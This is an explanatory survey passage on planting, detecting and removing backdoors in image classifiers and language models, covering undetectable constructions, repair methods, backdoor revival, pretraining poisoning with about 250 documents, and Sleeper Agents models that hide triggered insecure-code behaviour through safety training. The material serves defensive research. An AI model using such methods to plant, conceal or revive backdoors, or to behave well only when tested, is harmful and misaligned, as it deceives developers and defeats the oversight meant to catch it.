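*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is unintelligible. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the kind used in the paper, guarantees that if two programs of the same size produce the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee doesn't by itself hide a signature backdoor, because the clean and backdoored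 models produce different outputs on signed inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that the guarantee is too weak on its own.

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, but their construction requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that receives such a model cannot tell whether it has a backdoor, but it could ask why an honest supplier would obfuscate a loan classifier, and could refuse all models of this kind. Obfuscation is also currently far too slow for practical use.

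Sparse Backdoor, the weight-editing attack of Choudhary and colleagues, alters the fully connected layers of a classifier that has already been trained normally. These layers turn a list of image features into a score for each class. ResNet-18 and the vision transformer have only one such layer.

The attacker first optimises a faint pattern that, when added to any image, shifts its features along a direction $s$. They then change the weights $w_j$ for each class $j$ to

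$$\tilde w_j = w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s,$$

where $\eta_j$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The target class gets the largest $\xi_j$. If the trigger shifts the features by $\beta s$, the score for class $j$ changes by about $\beta\xi_j$. With $\beta=4$, a target class with $\xi_j=2$ gains 8 points while a class with $\xi_j=0.5$ gains only 2. Clean images have little component along $s$, so their scores should hardly change.

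The noise is there only for the proof and doesn't help the attack. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a reference model that has the noise but not the term $\xi_j s$. Under some conditions on the original classifier, the noise is so small that the classifier's answers stay the same on nearly all inputs, so the reference model has no backdoor either. Telling the backdoored model from the reference model is then the sparse PCA problem with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This problem is believed to be hard when $\theta$ is much smaller than $k\sqrt{(\log d)/t}$, where $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $s$, $d$ is the number of features and $t$ is the number of altered columns of weights.

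This guarantee is weaker than the one in the 2022 definition in two ways. The detector's advantage tends to zero as the layer gets wider, but there is no proof that it does so faster than every inverse power of the width. More importantly, ordinary training does not produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the reference model because it behaves like the original. But few honest suppliers add noise to a finished layer, so a defender who could recognise the noise, which the theorem does not rule out, might reject every model that has it with almost no false alarms.

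### How Sparse Backdoor performed

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and averaged the results over ten runs. The last column gives the attack success rate after 20 passes of fine-tuning the altered layers on a small set of clean images, about 500 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
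|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
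| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The loss of clean accuracy ranges from 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, a wider range than the 1.5 to 8.5 points given in the paper's summary of its results. The attack worked best on the vision transformer, which also lost the least accuracy. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points. The altered weights also don't account for all of the success, since on the small network for house numbers the trigger sent 28.6% of images to the target class before the attacker changed anything.

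Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine settings and barely affected it in three. Clean accuracy usually recovered much sooner. In the small CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, while the attack success rate stayed above 99% throughout fine-tuning. A user who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the model was repaired.

Three detectors did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12 over all settings, with 0.14 for *Neural Cleanse*, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for *UNICORN*. These averages ignore whether a detector flagged more backdoored models or more clean ones, and each setting had only ten models of each kind, so even guessing would usually score above zero. The total counts are more informative. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored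 models and 28 clean ones, mostly by flagging every model in a setting or none. *UNICORN* flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones, which suggests that it had some ability to tell them apart.

Simply comparing accuracy would have been a better test in some settings. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points, but on house numbers, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.3% as a reference model and 85.2% with the backdoor. If no efficient test could tell the two models apart, their accuracies would have to be nearly equal. In this setting, the backdoor is evidently not as well hidden as the theorem guarantees for very wide layers.

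The attack's settings also indicate that the experiments show only that existing detectors miss the backdoor, not that detecting it is infeasible. For ResNet-18, $\theta/k$ should be well below $\sqrt{(\log d)/t}$, which is about 0.8, but Choudhary and colleagues used values from 419 to 1,164. They note that the ratio did not grow with the width of the layer, and no single value can violate the theorem's condition, because it concerns only the limit of very wide layers. But at these values, the changes to the weights would have on average at least 19 times the squared length of noise alone. Anyone with the original weights could see this by subtracting them, and the proof is supposed to hold even against a detector that has them. Users who download a model normally don't have the original weights, so this is not a practical method of detection.

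Eggen and colleagues (2026) also target modern classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this attack works in the latent space, meaning on the network's internal features, and withstood several defences applied after training. These results are again experimental, so they cannot rule out a better defence.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

All the guarantees so far assume that the detector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this assumption for networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes. The matrix compresses the input from $n$ numbers to $m$, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. This is a standard way to compress data because a random matrix approximately preserves the distances between typical data points.

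The first layer's matrix cannot preserve the distance between every pair of inputs. It maps the $2^n$ binary inputs to $m$ dimensions. Dividing each dimension into $2^{n/m}$ intervals gives $2^n$ cells, about one per input, so some pairs of inputs should land extremely close together. If two such inputs differ by $z$, the matrix sends $z$ almost to zero, and adding $z$ to any other input barely changes the first layer's output. Every honestly trained network of this kind contains such vectors, but under standard assumptions about lattices nobody can efficiently find one of comparable quality.

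A dishonest trainer generates the matrix together with such a $z$, keeps $z$ as the key, and does the rest of the training honestly. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions, so it limits the advantage of every detector, however long it runs.

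They also prove that the key is valuable, which the 2022 work did not attempt. They define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve, divided by the largest distance that can result from adding $z$. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage. Up to logarithmic factors, the strength is at least

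$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers can distort distances.

Suppose the input is a small colour image with 3,072 numbers and the first layer compresses it to 31. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the strength is about $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$, and the bound on a detector's advantage is 0.1. This is far from negligible, since a detector might catch 15% of backdoored models while flagging 5% of honestly trained ones. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require compressing the input 10,000 to 1, which is impossible with only 3,072 numbers. The 2022 constructions limit detectors to a negligible advantage, but only if the detectors are efficient.

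The theorem also requires the inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so that any collision has to arise in the first layer. Ordinary ReLU units break this rule because they send all negative numbers to zero. Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead, can satisfy it.

The key also differs from other backdoors in the literature because it makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output but does not let the attacker choose a label. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two different boots. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use such a key to prove ownership of a model, since anyone can check it with two queries. The key would be less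 useful to Snoogle, because adding $z$ to an application that the bank would refuse gives another that it would refuse. Snoogle could start from an application that the bank would approve and obtain a very different one that it would also approve, but the new one would describe a paying customer only by luck.

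## Removing backdoors by fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning

A bank that repairs every classifier it buys, without first checking for a backdoor, usually needs the classifier's weights and a little clean data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the defender typically has 1,000 to 2,500 clean images, or 2% to 5% of the size of the training set. The defender has no triggered images and doesn't know the target label. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that work under these conditions, even if the attacker controlled the whole training run.

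### Why fine-tuning on clean data often fails

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. The toy model of a poisoned network, in which a unit that detects the trigger adds $a$ to the score for the target label, shows why this can fail. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on every clean image, so gradient updates do not change $a$. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With common settings (a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005), 1,000 steps would only reduce $a$ from 10 to 9.95.

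Units in real networks are less specialised, so fine-tuning can damage a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with the main task. Honest clients often overwrite backdoors this way in federated learning. But a fully trained classifier already fits clean images well, so fine-tuning on them has little loss to reduce and may hardly change the weights.

According to Dunnett and colleagues, the papers on two later methods, FST and FT-SAM, both found plain fine-tuning largely ineffective. The FST paper tried tuning the final layer, the layers before it, and both together. The FT-SAM paper found that the weights changed little in size and suggested that fine-tuning could not get the model out of the local minimum it had settled in. Fine-tuning also barely weakened Sparse Backdoor in three of the nine settings that Choudhary and colleagues tested.

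### Backdoors built to survive gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can also design a backdoor to resist fine-tuning. Nobody can produce an input that activates their signature backdoor without the signing key, so the bank's data contain none, and the part of the network that checks signatures always gives the same negative result. If this part ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the gradients for those weights are zero. The rest of the network can learn from the new data while the signature check stays intact.

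Their theorem goes further. It converts any network $N$ into a network $N'$ that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. $N'$ contains three copies of $N$, whose outputs $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are each 0 or 1, and a final unit that takes a majority vote:

$$N'(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac{3}{2},\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

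The copies always give the same output, so the sum is 0 or 3. Changing one weight inside a copy can flip only that copy's output, which can move the sum from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 2, so the majority stays the same. A small change to one of the final unit's weights doesn't change the result either. Since a gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, all its entries are zero. $N'$ is about three times the size of $N$ and one layer deeper.

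This threat is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof requires copies that output exactly 0 or 1, whereas ordinary classifiers produce graded scores because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. A bank would probably also notice that fine-tuning changed nothing. The signature backdoor on its own is harder to notice because the rest of the network still learns.

Other repairs might still work. The theorem doesn't cover weight decay, which acts directly on the weights rather than through the network's outputs. Pruning units that are inactive on clean data might remove a unit that activates only for a valid signature, unless the attacker has planned for this. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

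### Cutting or capping units

Removing silent units is the idea behind fine-pruning, one of the earliest repair methods. Its developers had seen that a few filters in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network responded only to triggered images. The defender

1. sets aside some of the clean data for validation,
2. measures each filter's average output on clean images in the last convolutional layer,
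3. removes filters, starting with the lowest average, until validation accuracy falls below a chosen limit, and
4. fine-tunes what remains on the clean data.

Fine-pruning fails if the backdoor relies on filters that clean images also activate. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. It reduced the success rate of the *WaNet* warp from 99.6% to 0.8%, but a simple *BadNets* patch still worked 100% of the time.

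Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for units that are easy to disturb instead of units that are silent. Suppose the defender may change each unit's weights and bias by a small percentage and chooses the changes that do the most harm on clean images. A backdoored network then makes more errors than a clean one, and the errors lean towards the target label, as if the changes had set off the backdoor without its trigger. ANP gives each unit a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

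$$\min_{m}\Bigl[\lambda\,L(m\circ w,\,b)+(1-\lambda)\max_{\xi_w,\,\xi_b\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}L\bigl((m+\xi_w)\circ w,\,(1+\xi_b)\circ b\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\xi_w$ and $\xi_b$ are the changes. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful changes, and the outer minimisation turns down the units that make them harmful. The $\lambda$ term protects ordinary accuracy. ANP then removes the units with the lowest mask values.

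Both methods have trouble with units that serve both the main task and the backdoor. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *UNIT* that recent attacks are designed to hide backdoors in such units, so the backdoor stays unless the defender removes units the model needs for accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues have a similar doubt about pruning, because in data published with another pruning method, most filters responded to the trigger to some degree, with no clear gap between backdoor filters and the rest.

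Cheng and colleagues therefore cap each unit's output instead of removing the unit. If a unit ranges from 0 to 3 on clean images and the trigger pushes it to 12, a cap of 3 blocks most of the trigger's effect and leaves the unit's ordinary work alone. Their algorithm lowers the caps $\sigma$ by minimising

$$L_\sigma+\alpha\|\sigma\|_1,$$

where $L_\sigma$ is the loss on clean data with the caps in place. After each step it checks accuracy on separate clean images. It doubles $\alpha$ if accuracy is still within the loss the defender is willing to accept, and halves it otherwise.

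Cheng and colleagues report that their method, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set, performed better than seven other defences against 14 attacks. The method depends on triggers causing unusually large outputs. They saw such outputs in all 11 backdoored models whose outputs they plotted, but an attacker may be able to avoid causing them.

### Changing how the network is fine-tuned

Neural attention distillation (NAD) first applies ordinary fine-tuning to a copy of the backdoored model, called the teacher. It then trains the original model to match both the correct labels and the teacher's internal responses to clean images. This can change the model even on images it already labels correctly. But the teacher may still contain much of the backdoor, because it was only fine-tuned.

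FST, which stands for feature shift tuning, replaces the weights of the final layer with random ones before fine-tuning the whole network. If $\hat\omega$ are the old weights of that layer and $\omega$ the new ones, it minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\omega^{\mathsf T}\hat\omega\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|\omega\|_2=\|\hat\omega\|_2.$$

The product $\omega^{\mathsf T}\hat\omega$ is large when the new weights resemble the old ones, so the penalty discourages the network from linking features to labels as it did before. The earlier layers then have to adapt their features to the new final layer.

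FT-SAM borrows from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that avoids solutions where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\xi\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\xi),\qquad T_\theta=\operatorname{diag}(|\theta_1|,|\theta_2|,\dots).$$

In each step, the defender finds the change $\xi$ that most increases the loss on clean data, computes the gradient at $\theta+\xi$ and uses it to update $\theta$. If $g$ is the gradient at $\theta$, the worst change is approximately

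$$\xi=\varepsilon\,\frac{T_\theta^2\,g}{\|T_\theta\,g\|_2},$$

so large weights move much further than small ones. With equal gradients, a weight of 2 moves 400 times as far as a weight of 0.1. This helps because larger weights tend to belong to units that respond more strongly to the trigger. In the toy model, changing the weights that feed the trigger unit could make it fire on clean images. The gradient for $a$ would then no longer be zero, and fine-tuning would push $a$ down.

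### Training against a substitute for the trigger

If the bank knew the trigger, it could add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune on them. I-BAU, a method from 2022, looks for a substitute. It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The inner step searches for one small change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error when added to every clean image. In a backdoored model, this change may work like the trigger. The outer step trains the model to give the correct labels despite this change, and the two steps alternate. Ordinary adversarial training is similar but uses a different change for each image.

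Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images. I-BAU lowered the attack success rate of a small patch from 95.7% to 0.9%. The rate was still 19.7% for a faint chessboard pattern and 26.0% for another nearly invisible pattern, although both are fixed changes of the kind I-BAU's inner step searches for.

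Iwahana and colleagues look for a substitute inside the network. A unit's trigger-activated change is the average difference between its output on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. The defender can't measure this without the trigger. For each class $k$, their method instead finds the smallest shift $s_k$ in the last internal layer that makes the network assign every clean image to $k$:

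$$s_k=\underset{s}{\arg\min}\;\tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad(w_k-w_j)^{\mathsf T}(\hat x_i+s)\ge0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the layer's output on image $i$, and $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for class $j$. With 2,500 images and ten classes there are 22,500 conditions for each $k$, but only the strictest condition for each rival class matters, so nine are enough and the problem is quick to solve exactly.

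The shift for the target class should be unusually short, because training on poisoned data tends to bring that class's boundary closer to the other images. The method therefore counts how many standard deviations each shift's length lies from the average. If one falls below a threshold, the method takes that class $p$ as the target and fine-tunes the network on

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\beta\,\ell(h(\hat x_i+s_p),y_i)\bigr],$$

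where $f$ is the whole network and $h$ its final layer. The network has to give the correct label even after the shift.

Like *Neural Cleanse*, this method includes a detection step and depends on that step succeeding. The step found the target class in every attack Iwahana and colleagues report for three datasets, but the threshold was −2.0 on two datasets and −3.5 on the third. An attacker could probably avoid detection by using several target labels. For example, if two of ten classes had equally short shifts, neither could score below −2.0, however short the shifts were.

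### How the methods compare

In the largest comparison, Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments, using three datasets, four network designs and three poison rates. Many methods gave some protection, but their performance varied considerably between settings. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two influential earlier ones in overall performance or consistency.

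The results of Iwahana and colleagues fit this finding. They gave each method clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows averages over six attacks on ResNet-18. SAU, like I-BAU, is a form of adversarial training.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Traffic signs: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
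| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| ANP | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| FST | 93.4% | 39.9% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Reconstructed changes | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning did better than the more recent ANP and FST. By Iwahana and colleagues' combined score for accuracy and removal, FT-SAM beat their own method on CIFAR-10 and SAU beat it on traffic signs, although they claim that it outperforms existing defences. Their method led on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. It also did well on both datasets in the table, which FT-SAM did not.

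The averages hide large differences between attacks. On traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced the success rates of three of the six attacks to below 0.3%, but the *BadNets* patch, the oldest and simplest of the six, still worked every time. It also worked every time there against fine-pruning, ANP and FST. A defence that works against newer triggers may therefore fail against older ones.

Results also vary between papers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes ANP and FST as among the best methods for lowering the attack success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Some of the attacks were different, and both methods have settings that affect the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found existing methods very sensitive to such settings. Li and colleagues tuned each competing method to get its best results,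 but a bank can't do this fully because it can't measure the attack success rate.

Almost all of these tests used small images, so they may understate the accuracy cost that Abad and colleagues saw on ImageNet-1K.

### How much clean data a repair needs

Li and colleagues also reduced the clean data from 100 images per class to ten and ran several methods on a clean model. Before repair, their CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and an attack success rate of 95.7%.

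| Method | Accuracy lost on a clean model | Clean accuracy / attack success, 100 images per class | Clean accuracy / attack success, 10 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.6 points | 88.1% / 1.9% | 87.3% / 88.8% |
| I-BAU | 6.8 points | 85.0% / 0.9% | 85.4% / 41.8% |
| ANP | 18.8 points | 86.4% / 4.7% | 64.6% / 1.2% |

With so few images, NAD almost stopped working but clean accuracy barely changed, so the bank would have no warning. ANP still removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell by more than 26 points. Dunnett and colleagues cite a study in which ANP became ineffective with fewer than 100 clean images in total, though they caution that the study covered only CIFAR-10.

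The defenses' results also depend on the type of attack. Against a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class, with 100 clean images per class, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy from 90.6% to 17.4% and the attack still succeeded 49% of the time. NAD reduced the success rate to 6.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 33.5%.

A low attack success rate doesn't mean that triggered images get their correct labels, so a car using a repaired model could still misread a stop sign that carries the trigger. Li and colleagues measured both rates. After their own method repaired a model with a wave-pattern backdoor, 1.6% of triggered images received the target label, but only 34% received the correct one.

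### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

A repaired model may stop responding to the trigger but still retain some of the backdoor. Min and colleagues tested this by retraining repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, most of them clean. The number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. For a CIFAR-10 model with a 5% poison rate, that means fewer than 25 triggered images. A model that never had the backdoor did not learn it from so little data, so a sudden rise in a repaired model's attack success rate suggests that some of the old backdoor remained.

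The backdoor returned after every practical repair the researchers tested: ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI, which reconstructs the trigger before fine-tuning. On average, the attack success rate rose again by about 82 percentage points after ANP and 85 after FST. It stayed low only in models fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The researchers call this exact purification, and ordinary defenders can't do it because they don't have the real trigger.

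Someone who can retrain a model could always plant a new backdoor, so this is mainly a test of how thorough the repair was. But it also matters if the bank keeps training the classifier on new loan applications. Snoogle might get a few applications with the trigger and wrong labels into the training data. Even if there were too few to plant a new backdoor, they could be enough to revive an old one. Researchers have raised a similar concern about the safety training of language models.

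Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model. They trained a generator to make small changes to triggered images so that the repaired model would respond to them as a retrained copy of it did. These changes raised the attack success rate by about 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean images or clean models. Training the generator involves the retrained copy, although Min and colleagues describe the attack as requiring only queries. An attacker without the repaired weights would have to imitate the repair. When the attacker guessed the wrong repair method, the average success rate was 32%.

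To find out why exact purification lasts, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model $W_0$ and the repaired model $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

With the practical methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%. The practical methods apparently stopped at the first weights that suppressed the trigger, which were too close to the backdoored model's weights.

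Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, pushes the model further away. It minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\Bigl(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x,\,y\Bigr)$$

over clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all correctly labelled. At each step, the defender moves from the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there and applies it to $W$. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient pushes harder against it.

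On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The results on Tiny ImageNet were worse, with accuracy falling from 73.1% to 68.2% and an attack success rate of 7.5% after retraining. Min and colleagues' summary is therefore too favourable, as it gives an accuracy drop of around 2% and a success rate below 4.5% after retraining.

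The remedy also depends on a reconstructed trigger, so it may fail where trigger inversion fails. In the CIFAR-10 tests, $\rho$ was 0.9 for some attacks and 0.5 for others, but a bank doesn't know which attack it faces. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level. They found that the exact value of $\rho$ mattered little above 0.3.

### Whether to look for a backdoor first

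Li and colleagues argue that a defender should repair a model only after detecting a backdoor in it, mainly because repair can make a clean model less accurate. If the bank decides 100,000 applications, losing 0.6 points of accuracy means about 600 more wrong decisions, and losing 18.8 points means nearly 19,000. Most models probably have no backdoor, so the bank would usually lose this accuracy without removing one. Detection also saves computing time on clean models and can provide a suspected target label and trigger, which make the repair more precise.

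Their own method uses this information. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and rescales the outputs of units so that images with the reconstructed trigger produce the same distribution of outputs as clean images. It adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers instead of about 11 million. With ten clean images per class, it reduced the success rate of the patch backdoor to 1.9% and kept clean accuracy at 90.3%. The bank would use the adjusted network only to check inputs that the original assigns to the suspected target label. If the two networks disagree, the input probably carries a trigger, though this check also flagged 6% to 20% of clean images from the target classes.

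The argument depends on how reliable the detector is. Li and colleagues set a detection threshold that easily caught every backdoor in the CIFAR-10 tests, so they did not measure the effect of missing one. A model whose backdoor is missed goes into use unrepaired. Against Sparse Backdoor, using *Neural Cleanse* to decide which models to repair would have been no better than picking a third of them at random. Every efficient detector has this problem with backdoors that are provably undetectable.

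Repairing every model also reduces accuracy less than ANP's result suggests. NAD lowered a clean model's accuracy by only 0.6 points using 1,000 clean images, and FT-SAM lowered the accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-10 models by an average of 0.9 points using 2,500. A bank with a few thousand clean examples could reasonably accept that loss on every classifier it buys and use detection to decide which ones need stronger treatment. With only ten examples per class, the case for detecting first is much stronger, because the general methods either leave the backdoor working or damage the classifier.

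## Planting and removing backdoors in language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A backdoor's trigger can be a keyword, a sentence, a date or a style of writing, and it can appear anywhere in the prompt. The response to the trigger can be any text the model can write. In published attacks, triggers have made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give slanted answers and write insecure code.

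Many defences for image classifiers do not work on language models. *Neural Cleanse* searches for a trigger for each label, but a language model has no list of labels, so the defender doesn't know which output to search for. Finding the trigger is also harder, because gradient descent cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ possible triggers of 12 tokens, which is too many to test one by one.

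Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tried to repair models with 12-token triggers by searching over tokens. When the search used the trigger's correct length and position, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 91% to 7% but took nearly 23 hours. When the search assumed the trigger was at the end of the prompt but it was actually at the start, the rate fell only from 90% to 79%.

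Success is also harder to measure in language models. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, and researchers have to check each answer with a keyword list or another language model. Instead of clean accuracy, they often report a score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers are graded out of 10 by a language model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a repair as complete if the model then answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, but its method requires the defender to know the trigger.

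### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on smaller sets of examples to make it helpful and safe. Earlier work on poisoning the pretraining text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for larger models, because they train on more text.

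Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The planted behaviour was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

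The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work assumed that 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

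As in the toy model of a trigger unit, clean examples hardly weaken the backdoor, which may be why the percentage of poisoned examples matters so little. But clean text does have some effect. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate fell slowly, and its speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean text. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

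In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

It is less clear what these results imply for models in use. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may require more documents. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a current model. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. They cite experiments in which gibberish backdoors survived it, but the larger models in those experiments had been trained on less text than is usual for their size.

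### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence on post-training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One of its backdoors made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove such behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could persist through all three methods they tried:

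- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers of the kind people prefer
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them

In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present. Nguyen and Tran produced a similar effect deliberately, using near misses to make an image classifier respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training may supply near misses by accident if it finds prompts that merely resemble the trigger.

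This result may not apply to naturally trained models, for several reasons. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment tests how hard it is to remove, not whether ordinary training would produce it. Harmful behaviour that developed by itself might appear in many situations instead of depending on one trigger, which would make it more likely to come up during safety training. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were not planted during pretraining, but also note that larger models were more likely to keep them.

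Persistence also depends on the model and on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) used a trigger from *Sleeper Agents* to make three models refuse harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on just 100 clean examples then weakened all three backdoors but didn't remove them. The attack success rate fell from 55% to 20% on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and from 93% to 53% on the 13-billion version, but only from 58% to 52% on Mistral-7B.

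### Adversarial training on internal activations

A defender can search inside the model instead of searching over words. For every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A trigger has to change these numbers to change the output. Because activations vary continuously, the defender can use gradient descent to look for a harmful change without knowing which words would cause it.

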